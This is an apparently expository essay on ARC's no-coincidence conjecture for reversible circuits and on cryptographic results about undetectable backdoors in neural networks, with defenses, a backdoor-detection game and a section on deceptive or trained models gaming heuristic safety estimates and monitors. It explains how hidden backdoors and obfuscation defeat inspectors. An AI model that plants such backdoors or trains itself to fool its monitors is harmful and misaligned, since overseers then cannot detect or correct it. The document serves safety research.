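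In ARC's suggested distribution, a random circuit has n² layers of n gates, and each gate is one of the 40,320 reversible functions on three bits. At n = 10, the chance that a circuit has P is about 10^−445, but there are more than 2^15,000 circuits of 1,000 gates each, so many should have P by chance. These circuits don't refute the conjecture, because V can run each one on all million relevant inputs. That takes about a billion gate operations, the cube of the number of gates, which is still polynomial. At n = 20, a circuit takes fewer than 300,000 bits to describe, while the chance of P is about one in 2^1,500,000. No circuit of that size should have P by chance, and running every relevant input soon becomes impractical as n grows, so the conjecture is a substantive claim only for large n.

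### Versions that failed

ARC first tried the idea on graphs with three groups of n points, where points in different groups are connected at random with probability about 1/√n. With 10,000 points per group, such a graph has about a million triangles, give or take a few thousand. ARC counted a graph as an outrageous coincidence if it had somewhat more than n^1.75 triangles, or about ten million here. It looked for a verifier that runs in linear time, since a slower one could just count the triangles. Such a verifier exists, but for a fairly uninteresting reason. Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to other polygons and to permanents, and ARC concluded that these problems weren't rich enough.

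It next considered ordinary circuits with a single output bit, and required an explanation whenever a circuit outputs 1 on every input. This failed for two reasons. First, if random circuits output 1 about half the time, a verifier can run the circuit on seven inputs and accept if every output is 1. Fewer than 1% of random circuits pass this test, but it gives no information about how any of them work. Second, for many natural kinds of random circuit, always outputting 1 isn't surprising. Once two inputs produce the same values in one layer, they produce the same values in every later layer, so a deep circuit tends to merge all its inputs and output a constant.

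A third version had 2n input bits and n output bits, and required an explanation if no input gives an output of all zeros. Sampling can't test this, because at n = 100 even a random function would give all zeros only about once in 10³⁰ runs. Inputs can still merge in this version, but not if the gates are reversible, because reversible gates never send two inputs to the same output.

The choice of gates can make the conjecture trivial. As a reader pointed out in the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a circuit made only of Toffoli gates always sends all zeros to all zeros. P is then false for every such circuit, so a verifier that rejects everything satisfies the conjecture. ARC's distribution avoids this by allowing every reversible three-bit gate, but Neyman is open to revising the statement if someone finds another trick. He thinks an unsatisfying reason is more likely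 to make the conjecture true than false.

### Why 99% and not 100%

Showing that P is false is easy, since one bad input settles it. Showing that P is true is as hard as showing that an arbitrary circuit can never output 1. To see this, take any ordinary circuit D with n input bits and one output bit, and build a reversible circuit whose input has three parts of n bits each:

$$C(x,y,z) = \begin{cases} (x,y,z) & \text{if } D(x)=1,\\ (x,y,\bar z) & \text{if } D(x)=0,\end{cases}$$

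where z̄ is z with every bit flipped. Since x never changes, running C twice restores the original input, so C is reversible. Now let z be all zeros. The output ends in n zeros if D(x) = 1 and in n ones if D(x) = 0. A bad input for C is therefore an x that makes D output 1, and P(C) holds exactly when D is unsatisfiable, meaning that no input makes it output 1. (Neyman's footnote has "satisfiable" here, which is a slip.)

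If V had to reject every circuit without P, instead of 99% of random ones, its advice would give every unsatisfiable circuit a short, checkable proof of unsatisfiability. That would mean NP = coNP, which ARC, like most complexity theorists, doubts. Conversely, if NP = coNP, the conjecture is true, so refuting the conjecture would also prove that NP ≠ coNP and therefore that P ≠ NP. An unconditional refutation is thus probably a long way off.

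A counterexample is also hard to find because it would require an infinite family of circuits that have P but no short explanation. If someone proved that every circuit in the family has P, the proof could serve as the advice. A refutation would have to show indirectly that every verifier misses some circuit, without identifying the circuit.

Neyman suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has P by chance. He still thinks it is realistic to find a particular V that very likely works.

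The 99% condition makes V's task much easier, because V only has to detect structure that could lead to P. For instance, random circuits contain each type of gate in predictable proportions, and fewer than 1% have proportions that are far off. V can therefore accept any circuit with such unusual proportions without checking whether P holds.

### What acceptance is worth

For a certificate, we can treat an output ending in n zeros as a catastrophe, so P means the circuit never causes one. In the terms used for proof-based verifiers, V would be complete, because it accepts every safe circuit when given the right advice, but not sound, because it also accepts some unsafe ones.

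Neyman gives an example where V has to accept unsafe circuits. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible pattern. The first n bits don't affect whether the output is bad, so only 2ⁿ cases matter. Each gives a bad output with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the expected number of bad cases is 1 and the chance of none is about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept the 37% of these circuits that have P. If nothing distinguishes them from the rest, V must also accept the other 63%, on the grounds that the first n bits are untouched. At n = 10, those unsafe circuits give a bad output on at least one in 1,024 of the relevant inputs, about as often as an ordinary random circuit does. A heuristic estimator could at least output the 37% probability, whereas V can only accept or reject.

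The conjecture limits V's mistakes only on random circuits, so it leaves an attacker the same gap as the accuracy theorem for wide random networks. An attacker could use the construction above with a D that outputs 1 only when x is a secret password. V could accept every such circuit and still satisfy the conjecture.

Someone can find a circuit that V wrongly accepts without trying to fool V. If V wrongly accepts 1% of random circuits, drawing circuits until V accepts one takes about 100 draws and almost certainly yields a circuit that lacks P. That is under 7 bits of selection, and training a neural network involves far more. A developer who trained a network to pass V would therefore be searching for the cases where V is allowed to be wrong.

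Good advice could exist, as the conjecture claims, without anyone being able to find it. For example, someone might use cryptography to hide why a circuit has P. This need not contradict the conjecture, because the person who hid the reason could still supply it as advice, but the existence of that advice wouldn't help an inspector who has only the circuit.

### Whether there is always a reason

ARC has some experimental evidence for the conjecture. Its researchers generated small reversible circuits with property P and could immediately see why P held. This isn't very strong evidence, because random examples will mostly have the most common structure, while the conjecture covers every circuit with P, including the strangest. The experiment also provides little evidence about large circuits.

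One critic in the comments called the general principle "almost certainly false". Some patterns in mathematics hold for a long time before they break, and a theorem of Gödel's implies that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs. The critic thought it would be an enormous coincidence if the two never occurred together. ARC answered that a reason can be a heuristic argument instead of a proof, and that V doesn't have to read its advice as a proof. The critic replied that any system of heuristic arguments would have the same kind of limit, and that most mathematical truths have no better explanation than that someone checked them.

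ARC can accept the last point. If a simple program stops after exactly 100 steps, nobody should expect a deep reason, because many programs stop and each has to stop at some step. The critic needs a truth that is both unexplained and far too unlikely to be luck. Gödel's theorem provides statements with no short proof, but that doesn't make them too unlikely to be luck. However, ARC has no argument that rules out such cases, only the intuition it shares with Gowers.

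*Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) questions that intuition, arguing that theorems about the difficulty of proof make mathematical practice, as Gowers describes it, look strange. Neyman reports that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. Aaronson is also skeptical in *Theory and AI Alignment*, the write-up of an October 2025 talk. He suspects that when a network does have such an unlikely property, it may by default have it for some "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". In *refuting NCP*, an undated set of notes, awestover takes the view that the principle should hold for many compressible systems for "dumb reasons" but not in general. The notes also attempt to refute some variants, but awestover has since marked these attempts as not counting. Nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation of ARC's version.

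### Raising the 99%

Neyman chose 99% partly for simplicity. He suspects that V could reject all but an exponentially small share of random circuits, or that it could reject any share below 100% if it had longer advice or more computation.

One reader found a way to do the second, given an extra assumption. Call C a false acceptance if V accepts it with some advice even though P(C) is false. That advice, together with an input that shows P(C) is false, proves that C is a false acceptance, so checking for false acceptances is a problem in NP. Every problem in NP can be quickly translated into the problem of whether P fails for some circuit. So a fast algorithm f can turn C into another circuit f(C), for which P fails exactly when C is a false acceptance.

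The improved verifier takes advice about both C and f(C), and accepts only if V accepts both. If C has P, it isn't a false acceptance, so f(C) also has P, and the right advice exists for the improved verifier to accept C. If C is a false acceptance, f(C) doesn't have P, so V may reject f(C) even though it accepted C.

The extra assumption is that V uses this opportunity in at least some fixed fraction δ of false acceptances. Each round then multiplies the rate of false acceptances by at most 1 − δ. With δ = 10%, it takes 22 rounds to get from 1% to below 0.1%. However, if each translation squares the size of the circuit, 22 rounds multiply the exponent in the running time by about four million, which is still polynomial but far too slow to run.

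The assumption may also be false, because translated circuits are not random. For example, the construction used earlier always gives a circuit that leaves two thirds of its bits unchanged. V might accept every circuit with such obvious structure, and then δ would be 0 and the extra rounds would not help. A translation that hid the structure might avoid this problem, but the argument doesn't include one. V's error rate is also still an average over random circuits, however many rounds it runs, so the password circuit could pass them all.

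### Versions for neural networks

ARC is interested in neural networks but chose reversible circuits, partly because random networks are harder to handle. Random networks, like ordinary circuits, can merge different inputs. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) works out when this happens.

They consider a wide network with random weights, scaled so that each neuron's input has variance 1. Take two inputs to the network, and let ρ be the correlation between the values that they produce at a neuron, over random choices of the weights. If σ is the activation function and z is standard normal, then the correlation at the next layer is approximately

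$$\rho' = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{c_k^2}{k!}\,\rho^k.$$

The numbers c_k are the Hermite coefficients from covariance propagation, and c₀ is the mean of σ(z). If ρ is 0, only the first term is left, so the two inputs stay uncorrelated only if c₀ is 0.

A very deep random ReLU network gives almost the same output for every input, because a ReLU's output has a mean of about 0.399 rather than zero when its input is a standard Gaussian. Two uncorrelated inputs have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and the correlation keeps rising toward 1. Subtracting 0.399 from the ReLU's output prevents this, and a small correlation then shrinks by about 27% per layer. The tanh function, an S-shaped curve through zero, already has a mean of zero and needs no adjustment. Dunbar and Aaronson show that the correlation between any two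 inputs that aren't multiples of each other shrinks to zero with depth exactly when the activation function σ is nonlinear and σ(z) has a mean of zero for a standard Gaussian z. Their result uses an approximation for wide networks, and for most activation functions the width has to grow exponentially with the depth for the approximation to hold.

Dunbar and Aaronson then propose a version of the conjecture for random tanh networks with n neurons per layer and a depth proportional to log n. P holds when none of the 2ⁿ inputs made of 1s and −1s gives an output whose n numbers are all negative. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true. As written, though, P isn't rare. Each output is all negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the expected number of such outputs is 1. If the outputs are close to independent, about 37% of networks have none, and no verifier could accept all of those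 while rejecting 99% of networks.

The version in Aaronson's talk has 2n input bits and n outputs, which raises the expected number to 2ⁿ and makes P outrageous again. It also uses 0s and 1s as inputs. With 1s and −1s, every input x has an opposite −x, and a tanh network without bias terms maps the two to exactly opposite outputs.

Reversible circuits still have one advantage over networks. Gay and colleagues proved that the circuits' outputs have exponentially small dependence on one another, while Dunbar and Aaronson proved only polynomially small dependence for networks. The difference matters because the estimate of e^(−2ⁿ) treats an exponential number of outputs as independent. A weaker bound requires only that every pair of outputs be independent. Chebyshev's inequality then limits the chance of P to 2⁻ⁿ, or about 0.1% at n = 10. This bound makes P rare but doesn't rule out that some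 circuits satisfy P by chance.

Another reader of *A computational no-coincidence principle* suggested a version closer to language models. Take a process that generates text far more predictable than random characters, and let P be the property that a transformer predicts this text well on average. For every transformer with this property, some advice must make V accept, and V must reject 99% of random transformers whatever the advice. The reader noted that V can't rely on a few fixed tests, because a transformer could predict well on average but badly on those tests. But the advice could list random numbers that make the process generate text the transformer predicts well, and V could run the process and check. A random transformer would probably predict none of the possible texts well, so V seems able to succeed without any explanation of how the transformer works, which is the same flaw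 as in ARC's one-bit circuits.

### What an answer would mean

Low prediction error, the surprising behavior ARC most wants to explain, is easy to measure by sampling. P, by contrast, is a claim about every input, so sampling can't confirm it. A proof of the conjecture would therefore be more relevant to claims such as "this model never causes a catastrophe" than to why a model predicts text well. Dunbar and Aaronson think such a proof would be evidence that rare behaviors leave detectable structure, which would make interpretability feasible. V would also be valuable in itself, because its advice strings would be heuristic explanations in a formal language, which ARC has been looking for since 2022. However, a V whose advice had no natural meaning would also satisfy the conjecture.

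Dunbar and Aaronson think that if the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits could be common and we should expect to find them inside AI models. This does not follow from the conjecture being false. The conjecture fails if each verifier misses even one kind of circuit, and the missed circuits could be contrived ones that no training process would produce. The importance of a refutation would depend on what kinds of circuits the verifiers missed. Neyman writes that a refutation might cause ARC to lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and to change direction.

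## Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

If some widely trusted assumptions hold, cryptographers can already build networks that would defeat every efficient verifier that is given no advice. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in certain simple networks that nobody can detect in a reasonable time, even with access to every weight. It also proved a weaker result for networks of every kind.

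In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on past applications. But the company may have built it so that a slight change to any application, such as to the last digits of the amount requested, gets the loan approved. The company could then sell these changes to applicants. The backdoors in earlier examples acted on a few special inputs, but this one can act on any input that someone who knows the secret has slightly altered.

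### What "undetectable" means

An honest trainer runs a training algorithm and gets a classifier h. A dishonest trainer runs a different algorithm and gets a classifier h̃ together with a secret key. Anyone with the key can turn an input into a nearby one that h̃ classifies the opposite way. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient algorithm A that outputs 0 or 1 satisfies

$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big| \le \mathrm{negl}(n).$$

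Here n measures the strength of the cryptography, like key length. As n grows, the bound negl(n) eventually falls below 1/nᵏ for every fixed k > 0. "Efficient" means that A runs in time polynomial in n.

A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if this holds when A can only run the classifier on inputs of its choice. It is *white-box undetectable* if this holds even when A sees the architecture and all the weights. In both cases the backdoor must leave the classifier's accuracy almost unchanged, or A could detect it by measuring accuracy. Inputs that activate the backdoor are therefore extremely rare among ordinary ones.

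Goldwasser and colleagues give three main constructions, each based on a different hard problem.

| Honest training algorithm | Undetectable to inspectors who | A detector would have to |
|---|---|---|
| Any | only run the classifier | forge a digital signature |
| Random Fourier features | also read the weights | solve hard lattice problems |
| One random layer of ReLU neurons | also read the weights | find a planted clique |

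A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, though anyone can check it. Secure signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of cryptography assumes that such functions exist. The backdoored classifier gives the same output as the original unless part of its input is a valid signature for the rest. An inspector who only runs the classifier can notice a difference only by submitting such an input, which would require forging a signature without the key. The same limit applies to every test set and every red team that works by trying inputs. Reading the weights doesn't help find such an input either, but it may reveal that the network contains a signature check, so this backdoor is not white-box undetectable.

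Random Fourier features is an older method for training a network with one hidden layer of neurons that compute cosines. It draws the weights into that layer at random from a normal distribution, keeps them fixed, and trains only the output weights. The dishonest trainer trains the output weights faithfully on the client's own data, but draws the fixed weights from a distribution that only looks normal. These draws follow a pattern along one secret direction, so moving an input slightly in that direction turns every cosine into almost exactly its negative, which reverses the classification.

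Distinguishing these draws from normal ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on such problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A detector for the backdoor could be used to solve these lattice problems. Given draws of unknown origin, someone could train an output layer on top of them and run the detector on the resulting network to learn which distribution the draws came from.

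The ReLU construction relies on the planted clique problem. In a random graph with a million nodes, where each pair is connected with probability 1/2, the largest group of nodes that are all connected to one another normally has fewer than 40 members. If someone secretly connects 200 nodes to one another, the group is unmistakable once found, but no known polynomial-time algorithm finds groups whose size is so far below the square root of the number of nodes. In the same way, the backdoor leaves a trace in the weights that an inspector with unlimited time could find. This construction is more limited than the cosine construction because its backdoor can only turn a negative classification into a positive one.

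### No certificate, or a wrong one

The definition of undetectability covers every efficient algorithm, including verifiers that nobody designed to look for backdoors. Suppose an efficient verifier V reads a network's weights, without advice, and checks the claim that no small change to a given input alters its label. If V accepts honest networks with probability p, then

$$\Pr[V \text{ accepts } \tilde h] \ge p - \mathrm{negl}(n),$$

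because V would otherwise be a detector. But the claim is false for the backdoored network, so a sound verifier never accepts it. The probability on the left is therefore zero, so p is at most negl(n). A sound verifier must reject almost every honest network, even if all of them are robust.

The proof method fails by giving no certificate, but a heuristic estimator always returns a number, so it fails by giving a confident certificate that is wrong. Let Y be 1 if some small change alters the label and 0 if none does. Suppose the estimator puts Y near 0 for honest networks because it finds no structure in them that would let a small change alter the label. It will then almost always put Y near 0 for backdoored networks too, where the correct value is 1.

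A more cautious estimator wouldn't solve the problem. If a fraction q of incoming networks have the backdoor and the rest are robust, the estimate with the lowest average squared error is q for every network. But q depends on how honest the suppliers are, which nobody can learn from the weights. Passing a heuristic check doesn't change the odds either. If 1% of networks have the backdoor and the check accepts 90% of robust networks, it also accepts about 90% of backdoored ones, so about 1% of the accepted networks still have the backdoor. Defeasible reasoning would allow someone with the key to correct the estimate by pointing out the secret direction, but the person with the key wants to keep it secret.

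The argument applies only to claims that the backdoor makes false. A claim about average accuracy on ordinary inputs remains true, and a heuristic estimate or a formal proof can correctly support it. Similarly, if the input distribution D describes ordinary use, a near-zero estimate of ARC's catastrophe probability may be correct for the backdoored network. The danger then comes from someone with the key who chooses inputs that D almost never produces.

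### Where the argument stops

Goldwasser and colleagues call undetectable backdoors a "significant theoretical roadblock" to certifying robustness, and say that this reasoning extends to any robust training algorithm that people may develop. The claim holds for inspectors who only run the classifier, but for verifiers that read the weights, it depends on whether the training algorithm has a white-box undetectable backdoor. They prove this for only two algorithms.

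Suppose an efficient, sound verifier can usually prove that networks from some training algorithm are robust around a given input. Then that algorithm has no white-box undetectable backdoor that works on that input within the proven distance, because the verifier would detect it. For example, α,β-CROWN can often prove this kind of robustness for some image classifiers, though only against very small changes to each pixel.

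The argument also doesn't rule out verifiers that take exponential time. Branch and bound can, in principle, determine whether any one of these ReLU networks is robust around an input, and it might do so in practice if the network is small enough. The cryptography can't hide a backdoor in a network so small that an inspector can try every possibility.

The argument also assumes that V gets no advice from the trainer. An honestly trained network may have a short proof that it is robust, which the trainer could supply. A dishonest trainer couldn't supply one for a backdoored network, because a false claim has no valid proof. But if anyone could efficiently find such proofs from the finished weights alone, V could find them without advice, which the argument rules out. The trainer would therefore have to use something it knows and V doesn't. With random Fourier features, the trainer may have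 no such knowledge, because the backdoor stays hidden even from an inspector who has the training data, and the random draws are themselves weights. The client would then need some control over training, for instance by supplying the random numbers.

### Obfuscated networks

Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether white-box undetectable backdoors exist for more general networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) partly answers this question using *indistinguishability obfuscation*. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees that if two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell which one an obfuscated program came from. Cryptographers showed in 2021 how to build such an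 obfuscator from well-studied assumptions.

Kalavasis and colleagues show how to obfuscate a neural network by converting it into a circuit, obfuscating the circuit and converting it back. They prove that any training algorithm followed by this step has a white-box undetectable backdoor, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. People who see inputs altered to trigger the backdoor cannot use them to make new ones. The cosine backdoor lacks this protection, because anyone who compares one altered input with its original learns the secret direction. Kalavasis and colleagues extend the result to language models by hiding the trigger in innocent-looking text, assuming that a suitable method of hiding messages exists.

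The theorem requires honest developers to obfuscate their networks too. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that companies might do so to protect trade secrets or private training data. But if honest companies release ordinary weights, an obfuscated network would stand out even though nobody could tell whether it had a backdoor. An inspector could then refuse to certify any obfuscated network, with little effect on honest developers. Kalavasis and colleagues also call the construction "purely theoretical", and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) still describes indistinguishability obfuscation as impractical.

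### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A client who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose adding random noise to each input and averaging the classifier's outputs, much as in randomized smoothing. This limits the effect of any small alteration, whoever built the classifier. To show that the average is also accurate, they have to assume that the correct answers change smoothly with the input, but nothing about the classifier's internal structure. The noise must be larger than the alteration. An attacker who knows how much noise the client adds can design a backdoor that uses larger alterations, and adding more noise in response may make the classifier useless.

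Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out another weakness of averaging over nearby inputs. An attacker who cares about one input, such as a friend's tax return, can corrupt the classifier's answers everywhere near it, so the average gives the corrupted answer too. The paper's method instead runs the classifier on inputs far from the one in question, an idea it illustrates with a program that adds numbers.

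Suppose the program gives wrong answers on 15% of pairs, scattered at random. To find x + y, we draw a random number u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results. Each of the three steps goes wrong about 15% of the time, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. The most common answer over many random values of u is almost certainly right. An error planted at the pair (x, y) does no harm, because the program almost never adds that pair directly.

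The same idea works for a classifier or predictor if the correct answers follow a simple enough rule. When they are close to a linear function, the defender can compute the answer at one input from the answers at several others. The defender can choose those other inputs so that each one alone looks like an ordinary random input, on which the model is probably right. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that this works for answers close to linear or polynomial functions. They also show how to build a whole clean model when the answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, such as a shallow decision tree.

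They count a defense as secure if its result is essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor. The result must be accurate on average but need not be right for the input the attacker chose. They make assumptions only about the correct answers, which nature determines, and not about the model, which the attacker may have designed.

A certificate could then cover the repaired system instead of the model inside it, as a smoothing certificate does. The assumption is hard to establish, though, and nobody has shown that the right answer to "is this reply harmful?" is close to a low-degree polynomial in any useful description of the text. If a task does have such a simple rule, the client might be able to learn the task without the supplier's model, so the defense is useful only if it takes less work than learning it from scratch. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe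 their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

### ARC's game between attacker and defender

An inspector's task is easier when they are given an input that might be the trigger, along with the network. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this version, in which the defender has to decide, while the network is in use, whether the current input is the trigger. The work was done for ARC, which uses backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment.

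The game fixes a class of functions that output 0 or 1, and proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class, with

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[f^*(x)\ne f(x)] \le \varepsilon \quad\text{but}\quad f^*(x^*)\ne f(x^*).$$

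4. The defender receives either f with a random input from D or f* with the trigger x*, each with probability 1/2, and must say which.

The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some strategy wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

The trigger has to be random because the game is otherwise too easy for the attacker. For the same reason, the attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger x*. Otherwise, for the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input, the attacker could let f output 1 only at x* and let f* output 1 only at some other random input. In both cases the defender would see a function with a randomly placed 1 and an unrelated random input, and could do no better than guess. The attacker would have removed a backdoor from f instead of adding one.

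If the defender has unlimited computing time, the result depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, which is the largest number d of inputs that functions in the class can label in all 2ᵈ possible ways. For example, functions that output 1 above some threshold and 0 below it have VC dimension 1, because no threshold gives 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

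$$\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where Θ hides a constant factor. Their proof puts the chance of losing between about dε/2 and 15dε when these are small. With d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, the best defender wins between 98.5% and 99.95% of the time.

The defender can win by relearning the function. It runs the suspect function on about 1/(5ε) random inputs, which is 200,000 in this example. This batch has at most a 20% chance of including an input where f and f* disagree. A learning algorithm then uses the batch to predict the output on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with new batches and flags the input if most predictions differ from the function's actual output. A rarer backdoor is easier to catch because it is less likely to appear in a batch. But if the class contains so many functions that changing one output always gives another equally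 ordinary function, relearning can't determine which output is the original.

That strategy can take exponential time. For efficient defenders, Christiano and colleagues show that a class is defendable whenever it is efficiently learnable, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can probably find a good approximation to any function in it from examples. The converse is false, at least in a model where every program can consult the same random function. Their counterexample is a class of random-looking functions that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn. Any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no f* close enough to f, and the defender wins by never reporting a backdoor. They have not found a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

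If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, efficient defense is impossible for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. In the proof, f is an obfuscated circuit whose outputs look random to anyone without its key, and f* differs from it only at x*. The proof uses a third circuit that behaves exactly like f but stores its answer at x* separately. Because the two behave identically, obfuscation hides the difference between them. Reversing the stored answer then gives f*. To notice the reversal, a defender would have to know the correct answer at x*. The third circuit's key no longer reveals that answer, which looks random without the original key. So no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, even when given the trigger.

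The defender's only obstacle is computation. With unlimited time, the defender would almost always win, because the VC dimension of these circuits is polynomial in n while ε is 2⁻ⁿ. Neural networks can implement any such circuit, so the impossibility extends to any class of networks large enough to include those implementations. Someone with the original key could easily find the trigger, which is one reason for an inspector to want access to the training process.

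Decision trees are a more encouraging case. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time, branching on each, until it reaches a leaf that gives the output. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to check how deep the leaf is. Suppose f and f* disagree at x*. They then disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves, and these inputs make up at least a fraction

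$$2^{-(\text{depth in } f)-(\text{depth in } f^*)}$$

of the total. That fraction can't exceed ε, so at least one of the leaves must be deep. Random inputs rarely reach very deep leaves in a tree of limited size, so the deep leaf is probably in f*. For trees with up to 1,000 leaves, the defender can flag any input that reaches a leaf at depth 17 or more. This raises a false alarm at most 1% of the time, and misses the trigger at most 1% of the time if f and f* differ on fewer than one input in ten billion.

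This defense takes about as long as running the tree once, far less than learning would take. Christiano and colleagues call it mechanistic because it depends on how the tree computes its answer and never runs the tree on other inputs. ARC would like to have this kind of method for neural networks, but it doesn't generalize easily. In a logical formula, for example, looking for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs can miss a backdoor. Thomas Read found a formula that differs from a simple one on a single input, yet each of its gates receives every combination at least one time in eight. Rewriting the formula in another form does expose the backdoor.

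The random trigger is also a strong restriction on the attacker. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead let the attacker choose the input, but not the distribution or the correct answers. Their setup better describes someone who wants one particular tax return approved. A defense that wins ARC's game 99% of the time could still fail on every input that such a person cares about.

### What the theorems say about ordinary training

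These results all describe what a determined attacker can do. None shows that ordinary training ever produces an undetectable backdoor, and nothing in gradient descent generates a secret key or disguises one distribution as another. Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that anything like their obfuscated circuit would arise by itself, but much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in an informal sense. ARC's difficulties with a network of 432 parameters suggest that a network can be very hard to understand even when nobody has tried to make it so.

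If the supplier may be dishonest, a certifier should consider the worst case, because the supplier chooses the network. No one can then claim that an efficient method detects every backdoor from the weights alone. The certifier would have to say which training algorithms the method covers and give a reason to think the supplier used one of them.

Even when the supplier is dishonest, the undetectability proofs for unobfuscated networks don't cover the kinds of network that companies deploy. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* notes that the 2022 white-box results cover only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. An inspector of such a network has to decide whether its weights were drawn from that distribution, and cryptographers know how to make that hard. Nobody has a comparable description of the weights that training produces in a deep network.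 This makes undetectability harder to prove, but it also leaves inspectors without a clear standard for what a clean network looks like.

Further training might also destroy a backdoor. The signature backdoor usually survives, because gradient descent does not change a signature check that has no effect on ordinary inputs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors could also survive. The question matters because developers normally start from random weights and then train every layer.

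Researchers have since tried to extend the results to modern networks, as in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026). The paper describes an earlier construction for transformer language models in which no efficient inspector can activate the backdoor, even with the weights, though the construction is not fully white-box undetectable. It also notes that some constructions have evaded only selected defenses, with no proof that they would evade others. Such results are weaker evidence than a theorem because a better detector might succeed.

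*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) concerns statistical white-box undetectability, which is stricter than the computational kind. The term usually means that the weights of honest and backdoored networks have nearly the same distribution, so even unlimited computing time would not help an inspector tell them apart. Whether a small change to a given input can alter a network's label depends only on the weights, so if such changes exist for nearly all the backdoored networks, they must also exist for nearly all the honest ones. A sound verifier would be right to reject both, and the dishonest trainer's only advantage would be knowing which change to make.

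## Whether a trained or deceptive model could exploit the assumptions

A heuristic estimate can go wrong without an attacker, unlike a backdoor, which someone has to plant. People may point out only the exceptions to the estimate's default assumptions that suit them, or training may find weights for which those assumptions fail. A deceptive model's bad behavior may also depend on structure that nobody has described to the estimator. These problems don't affect a sound proof, but it usually establishes a much weaker claim.

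### Showing only the arguments that help

The earlier example of estimating a sum of twenty digits shows how far someone can move an estimate by choosing which correct calculations to include. The true sum is 78 and the default estimate is 90. Nine of the digits are 5 or more. Someone who wants a high estimate can calculate only those nine, which add up to 60, and leave the other eleven at the default average of 4.5. The estimate is then 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5. Someone who wants a low estimate can calculate only the other eleven, which add up to 18, and get 18 + 9 × 4.5 = 58.5.

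Christiano and colleagues wanted estimators to combine arguments from several people partly for this reason. If both people submit their digits, the estimate is exactly 78. But this safeguard requires an opponent with access to the weights and enough computing time to look for what the other side left out, and a company that certifies its own model may not have such an opponent.

Another remedy is to give the estimator information about how someone chose the arguments. Given that the nine digits were all those of 5 or more, it would treat the other eleven as averaging 2, since they must be between 0 and 4. The estimate would be 60 + 11 × 2 = 82, which is much closer. ARC lists cherry-picking among its open subproblems. Solving it means ensuring that the way people find an explanation doesn't systematically bias the estimate. A team can introduce this bias unintentionally if it keeps looking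 for corrections while the estimated risk is too high and stops when it is low enough. Its final estimate will then tend to be too low.

A prover who selects the evidence can make a bound loose but not false. The nine large digits are enough to prove that the sum is between 60 and 159, and the eleven small ones that it is between 18 and 99. Both statements are true. But these ranges are 99 and 81 wide, while even the slanted estimates are off by only 31.5 and 19.5.

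### Training against the estimate

ARC wants to train the model until the estimated probability of a catastrophe is acceptably small. Training can lower the estimate by making the model safer, but also by finding weights for which the estimate is too low.

Suppose a developer has a thousand candidate models, each with a true catastrophe rate of one in a million, and an estimator that is typically off by a factor of ten in either direction. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the lowest of the thousand estimates will typically be about 1,700 times too low. If the developer picks that model, they will think its catastrophe rate is about six in ten billion, although it is no safer than the others. Gradient descent is a much more powerful search than choosing among a thousand candidates.

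Selection also biases sampling estimates, but the developer can correct for this by testing the chosen model on fresh inputs. Rerunning a deterministic estimator gives the same wrong answer. The theorems and conjectures in earlier sections don't help much, because they bound the average error over random networks or circuits, and training doesn't choose weights at random. Experiments have shown that models trained against a monitor can learn to defeat it.

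A proof is safe to train against. If U(θ) is a proven upper bound on the catastrophe rate for all weights θ, training that pushes U(θ) below one in a billion also pushes the true rate below one in a billion. But this training favors networks that are easy to verify, which may be less capable, like some of the CIFAR-10 networks described earlier. Even with a proof, training can also exploit mistakes in the catastrophe detector C.

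### Three conditions with a common cause

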